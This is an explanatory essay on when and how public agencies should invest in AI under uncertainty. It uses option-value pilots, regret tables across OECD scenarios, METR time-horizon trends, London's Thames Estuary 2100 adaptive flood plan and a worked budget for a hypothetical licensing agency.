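Much of an office project also doesn't get faster when models improve. Suppose a 36-month project consists of 24 months of approvals, training and data cleaning, and 12 months of work that AI speeds up. Only the 12 months count in the formula, and they fall below the 17-month threshold, so the project should start now.

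Putting METR's doubling time into the formula would be a worse mistake. A time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would give a threshold of about five months, and an office that followed the rule would postpone nearly every sizeable project. But a model whose horizon has doubled can complete longer jobs; it doesn't do the same job in half the time. For a particular job, it is more useful to estimate when a model will become reliable enough to do it.

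The case for waiting is strongest for work that only makes up for a weakness in current models. A council might pay $200,000 for software that converts handwritten forms into text because its model can't read them, and the next release might make that software useless. Mollick reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apparently gave entrepreneurs similar advice, saying that GPT-5 would fix most of GPT-4's limitations. Altman had an interest in saying this because he was selling the next model, but buyers can still ask whether each expense would be worth anything if the model were twice as good.

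### Paying a little to decide later

An institution can often pay for a small trial instead of choosing between buying now and waiting. Suppose an agency is considering a $1.2 million system to answer complicated complaints. Today's models can't do enough of the work, but managers think there is a 50% chance that the next one will. The system would bring benefits worth $2 million if it does and $600,000 if it doesn't. If the agency decides after the next release, the system will start later and the agency will lose a tenth of the benefits. A $100,000 pilot would let it test the new model on real complaints before it decides.

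| Choice | Next model can do the work | Next model can't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit today | +$800,000 | −$600,000 | +$100,000 |
| Wait, then commit without a pilot | +$600,000 | −$660,000 | −$30,000 |
| Run a pilot, then commit only if the model passes | +$500,000 | −$100,000 | +$200,000 |

After subtracting its cost, the pilot is worth $100,000 more than committing today. Economists call this gain option value, the value of being able to decide after learning more. Waiting alone does not create it, because an agency that waits and then buys without testing learns nothing about its own complaints. The agency also gives up some of the benefits of buying sooner.

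Committing today would have a higher average value than keeping the choice open if managers thought the next model had more than a 62.5% chance of doing the work, because the benefits lost to delay would outweigh the protection. Below about 17%, even the pilot would lose money on average. The result also depends on how accurate the pilot is. If it gave the right answer only 80% of the time, its average value would fall to $74,000, less than committing today. An agency that saves money by testing only a few easy cases may therefore lose most of the benefit of running a pilot.

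### Planning without probabilities

Those calculations need a probability, and the people who study AI closely don't agree on one. Researchers call it deep uncertainty when people neither know nor agree on how a system works or which numbers to put into it. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) describes one response, robust decision making, which dates back to 2003 work by Robert Lempert and colleagues. Planners look for a choice that does tolerably well in many futures, rather than the best choice for the most likely one.

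Several governments and international bodies have published futures that a planner can use for this. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a paper for the OECD, describe four, and consider the evidence too weak to rule any of them out:

- **Progress stalls.** AI in 2030 is much like AI in 2025, and people still have to supply context and check the results.
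- **Progress slows.** AI handles clearly defined tasks that take a person hours or days.
- **Progress continues.** AI does many professional computer tasks that take a person a month.
- **Progress accelerates.** AI matches or surpasses people at most or all kinds of thinking.

Britain's Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five scenarios, and AI progress continues in all of them. It treats what AI can do separately from how widely it is used, which makes it more helpful to institutions. For example, two scenarios have the same slowdown in AI progress but differ in whether few or many organisations adopt AI. It suggests that officials ask of each scenario, "if the world looked like this, what would it mean for my area?"

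This example shows how a robust choice differs from a bet. An office has four options, and the table gives an invented net gain for each over three years, in thousands of dollars, under the OECD paper's four scenarios.

| Choice | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Large system built around today's model | 200 | 150 | −200 | −500 | 1,500 |
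| Small contract that allows new models | −50 | 100 | 400 | 600 | 400 |
| Reorganise the office around future agents | −800 | −400 | 600 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best one for that scenario. If progress continues, for example, the small contract gains 400 and the reorganisation gains 600, so the regret from choosing the small contract is 200. A planner who wants to keep the largest regret as low as possible picks the small contract, although it isn't the best choice in any single scenario. The small contract loses a little if progress stalls, because the office has paid for flexibility it didn't need.

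A more cautious planner might compare only the worst outcomes. That rule favours buying nothing, which can't lose money, but it gives up a possible gain of $600,000 to avoid a possible loss of $50,000. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), which covers both rules in the context of climate policy, warns that the worst-case rule is often too conservative.

A robust choice can also mean acting early. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) compares policies across several models of the climate and the economy without assigning probabilities to the models. As its title indicates, the policy that holds up best across the models cuts emissions faster.

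The method's weakness is that someone has to choose the scenarios and fill in the table. A single extreme scenario can decide the result, however unlikely it is. A planner can check how much the result depends on these choices by changing the numbers. In the example, another choice would have a lower largest regret only if the small contract lost more than $800,000 in a stall, so the $50,000 estimate doesn't have to be exact.

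### Telling the scenarios apart

Planners also need to notice which scenario is unfolding. The OECD paper describes how METR's time horizon would change in each one. If progress stalls, the horizon levels off at twice its current length. If progress slows, each doubling takes 30% longer than the last. If progress continues at its current pace, the doubling time stays the same, and if it accelerates, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

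The paper's figures went out of date almost at once. In its stall scenario, software horizons level off at about four hours, but METR had measured almost five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 before the paper came out. Its projections start from GPT-5's horizon of 137 minutes and a seven-month doubling time, which would have put the best horizon in November 2026 at about 10 hours if progress continued and 11 to 14 hours if it accelerated. METR's actual figure, on new tasks, was 27 hours. A planner can keep the rules but should start from current figures, as the next table does with METR's 27 hours and 3.6-month doubling time.

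| Scenario | Horizon after 6 months | Horizon after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Stalls | 54 hours | 54 hours |
| Slows | 77 hours | 165 hours |
| Continues | 86 hours | 270 hours |
| Accelerates | 90 hours | 390 hours |

After six months, three of the four scenarios are too close to tell apart, because METR's estimates for single models can easily be wrong by more than the gaps between them. After a year the gaps are wider, but a twofold error could still hide the difference between a slowdown and steady progress. An office can therefore use the public trend as a yearly check, but its own test results are a better basis for action.

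### How London plans for a rising sea

Flood planners have more experience with this kind of problem than AI buyers do. They know that the sea is rising but not how fast, and new defences take decades to plan and build. The 2013 paper *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* set out a method for such cases. Planners map several sequences of actions in advance and agree on which observations would make them switch from one to another.

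London already had a plan of this type. It is based on a 90-centimetre rise in sea level by 2100 but can be adapted to a rise of up to 2.7 metres, according to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016). The plan names ten indicators to monitor. According to the agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*, staff review how the estuary is changing every five years, including its population, the condition of its defences and the latest climate projections, and update the plan every ten years.

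The ten-year review, published in 2021, found that the sea had been rising faster in recent decades and that defences were wearing out sooner because of climate change. According to *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, the Environment Agency then brought forward the deadline for upgrading defences upstream of the Thames Barrier, from 2065 to 2050. It also brought forward the deadline for deciding what should eventually replace or reinforce the barrier, from 2050 to 2040.

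On current projections, the chosen solution has to be in operation by 2070. The agency worked backwards from that deadline to get the 2040 date, because planning, approval and construction will take much of the time in between. The agency doesn't have to know today which solution is best. It had favoured two, but the review found that the costs and benefits of all the options had become more similar, so it kept them all open.

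The case is good evidence that a public body can keep such a plan going. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023) page lists a 15-year review, added in August 2026, so the reviews have continued for well over a decade. The case doesn't show that the method costs less or protects people better than a fixed plan would have, because only one of the two could be tried in London. AI also changes much faster than sea level, so an office needs to review its plan every few months, using a procedure simple enough for busy staff to repeat that often.

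### Will adoption take decades?

How much an institution should spend on preparing depends partly on how soon AI will change the way it works. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect this to take decades. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) distinguishes between inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting them, and argues that different factors limit the speed of each stage. A better model can appear suddenly, but organisations still have to find uses for it, make it safe and reorganise their work around it, as they did with electricity.

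Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to become far more advanced than it is today, so this view doesn't depend on AI models being weak. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they stress that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. In a July talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan says that the approach is right unless there is a break with the past, for example because AI systems start to improve themselves. Even then, he doesn't think any single laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work.

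The evidence on adoption so far is mixed. The Government Office for Science notes that ChatGPT grew from roughly 200 million weekly users in mid-2024 to about 800 million in late 2025, and that programmers have taken up AI at least as eagerly. But people can have accounts without their offices reorganising work around AI. In *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, Lambert (2026) finds that AI still plays only a minor part in most people's lives, and thinks the full transition could take a century.

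*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that gradual effects wouldn't show that AI is like earlier technologies, because a technology can spread slowly at first and still turn out to be different in kind. That is a fair logical point, but it doesn't establish when the difference would appear. METR found that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, which makes Narayanan's exception more relevant than it was in 2025, although models that improve faster would still have to pass the same security reviews.

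The two sides disagree less than they seem to about what a single institution should do. If adoption is slow because organisations need years to tidy their records, train staff and get approvals, an institution that wants to use AI has a reason to start those steps early. Suppose an agency needs 12 months to tidy its records and then 18 to buy a system, and a model good enough for its work will appear in 12 months. If it waits for the model before starting, it will have a working system in month 42, compared with month 30 if it tidies its records while it waits. The tidy records would be useful even if the model never appeared.

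Institutions that expect slow adoption still have reason to act. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, Narayanan advises policymakers to improve resilience and help AI spread into ordinary use.

The two views lead to different budgets. With $1.2 million for three years, a planner who expects adoption to take decades might spend about $400,000 a year, mostly on training and on improving how the office works, and treat AI tools like any other software. A planner who thinks the change could come within a few years would spend more in the first year on records, security and testing. That planner would also hold perhaps half the money in reserve, so that the office could expand without waiting for the next budget. The office can't use the reserve for anything else while it waits. Finance departments may also take back unspent money, so the budget needs to state what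 would release the reserve.

### A three-year plan for one agency

An imaginary licensing agency renews 120,000 licences a year. Staff time costs it $8 per renewal, and it estimates that an agent could do the job for $3, including having people check a sample. That would save $50,000 a month. In January 2027 the best agent it can buy completes 50% of its test renewals correctly. Two older models scored 30% and 40% on the same cases, which suggests a gain of about 10 points every six months. Managers will hand over renewals when an agent reaches 90%.

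Security approval, integration and training would take 12 months. Like the flood planners, the agency works backwards. At the current pace the score will rise by about 20 points during those 12 months, so preparation should start when it reaches 70%:

trigger = required score − (expected gain per month × months of preparation)

If the pace holds, the score will reach 70% in January 2028 and 90% in January 2029, just as the preparation ends. An agency that waited for 90% before preparing would hand over renewals a year later and lose $600,000 in savings. Preparing early costs $250,000, which the agency would waste if scores stopped rising at 75%. Early preparation is therefore worthwhile if the chance of reaching 90% on time is above about 29%.

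The agency splits its $1.2 million into three parts. It spends $400,000 in 2027 on tidying records, building connecting software and collecting test cases, all of which would be useful in all four scenarios. Another $200,000 pays for three years of tests and a small letter-drafting service, so that staff learn to work with AI. The agency keeps the remaining $600,000 in reserve until results justify spending it.

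Managers review the results every January and July, about ten weeks before they have to take up or decline the next six-month option in the contract. They also hold a review whenever a supplier announces the retirement of a model. The plan sets these triggers:

| Indicator | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Renewals an agent completes correctly | 70% at a review | Release $250,000 for approval, integration and training |
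| Renewals an agent completes correctly | 90% on two different sets of cases | Release $350,000 and hand over renewals, with staff checking a sample |
| Progress on renewals | Gain of less than 5 points in 18 months | Give back the reserve and look for a longer, cheaper drafting contract |
| Cost per renewal, including checks | Above $5 for three months | Stop expanding, then renegotiate or change supplier |
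| Personal data sent to the wrong person | One case | Stop that use the same day, until the security official approves a fix |
| Access to the current model | Notice that it will end | Test the fallback model within ten working days |

A named manager is responsible for each row and has to bring a decision to the agency's director within two weeks of a trigger. The director can decide against the planned action but has to record why. Without that rule, staff could easily explain away an unwelcome result, or continue a disappointing project because they had already spent so much on it.

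The agency can test the plan against the OECD paper's scenarios. If progress stalls, the score is still about 53% in July 2028, and the agency gives back $600,000 after spending about $500,000, but keeps its tidy records and drafting service. If progress slows to 5 points every six months, the score reaches 70% in January 2029, but starting preparation then would be too early, because the score would be only 80% when preparation ended. The agency therefore has to recalculate the trigger at every review, and at this slower pace the trigger rises to 80%.

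The plan works least well if AI improves suddenly. If a new model scored 92% in spring 2027, the results would release the whole reserve at once, but the agency would still need a year to prepare and would lose $50,000 in savings every month. It could shorten the preparation by four months if it spent $50,000 at the start of 2027 on the slowest part of the security paperwork. This would save $200,000 if the jump came that year. If it didn't, the paperwork would go out of date and the agency would have to pay for it again. The early spending is worthwhile only if managers think the chance of such a jump is above 20%. A manager persuaded by Narayanan and Kapoor would probably reject it, while one who expects AI to speed up its own development might approve it.
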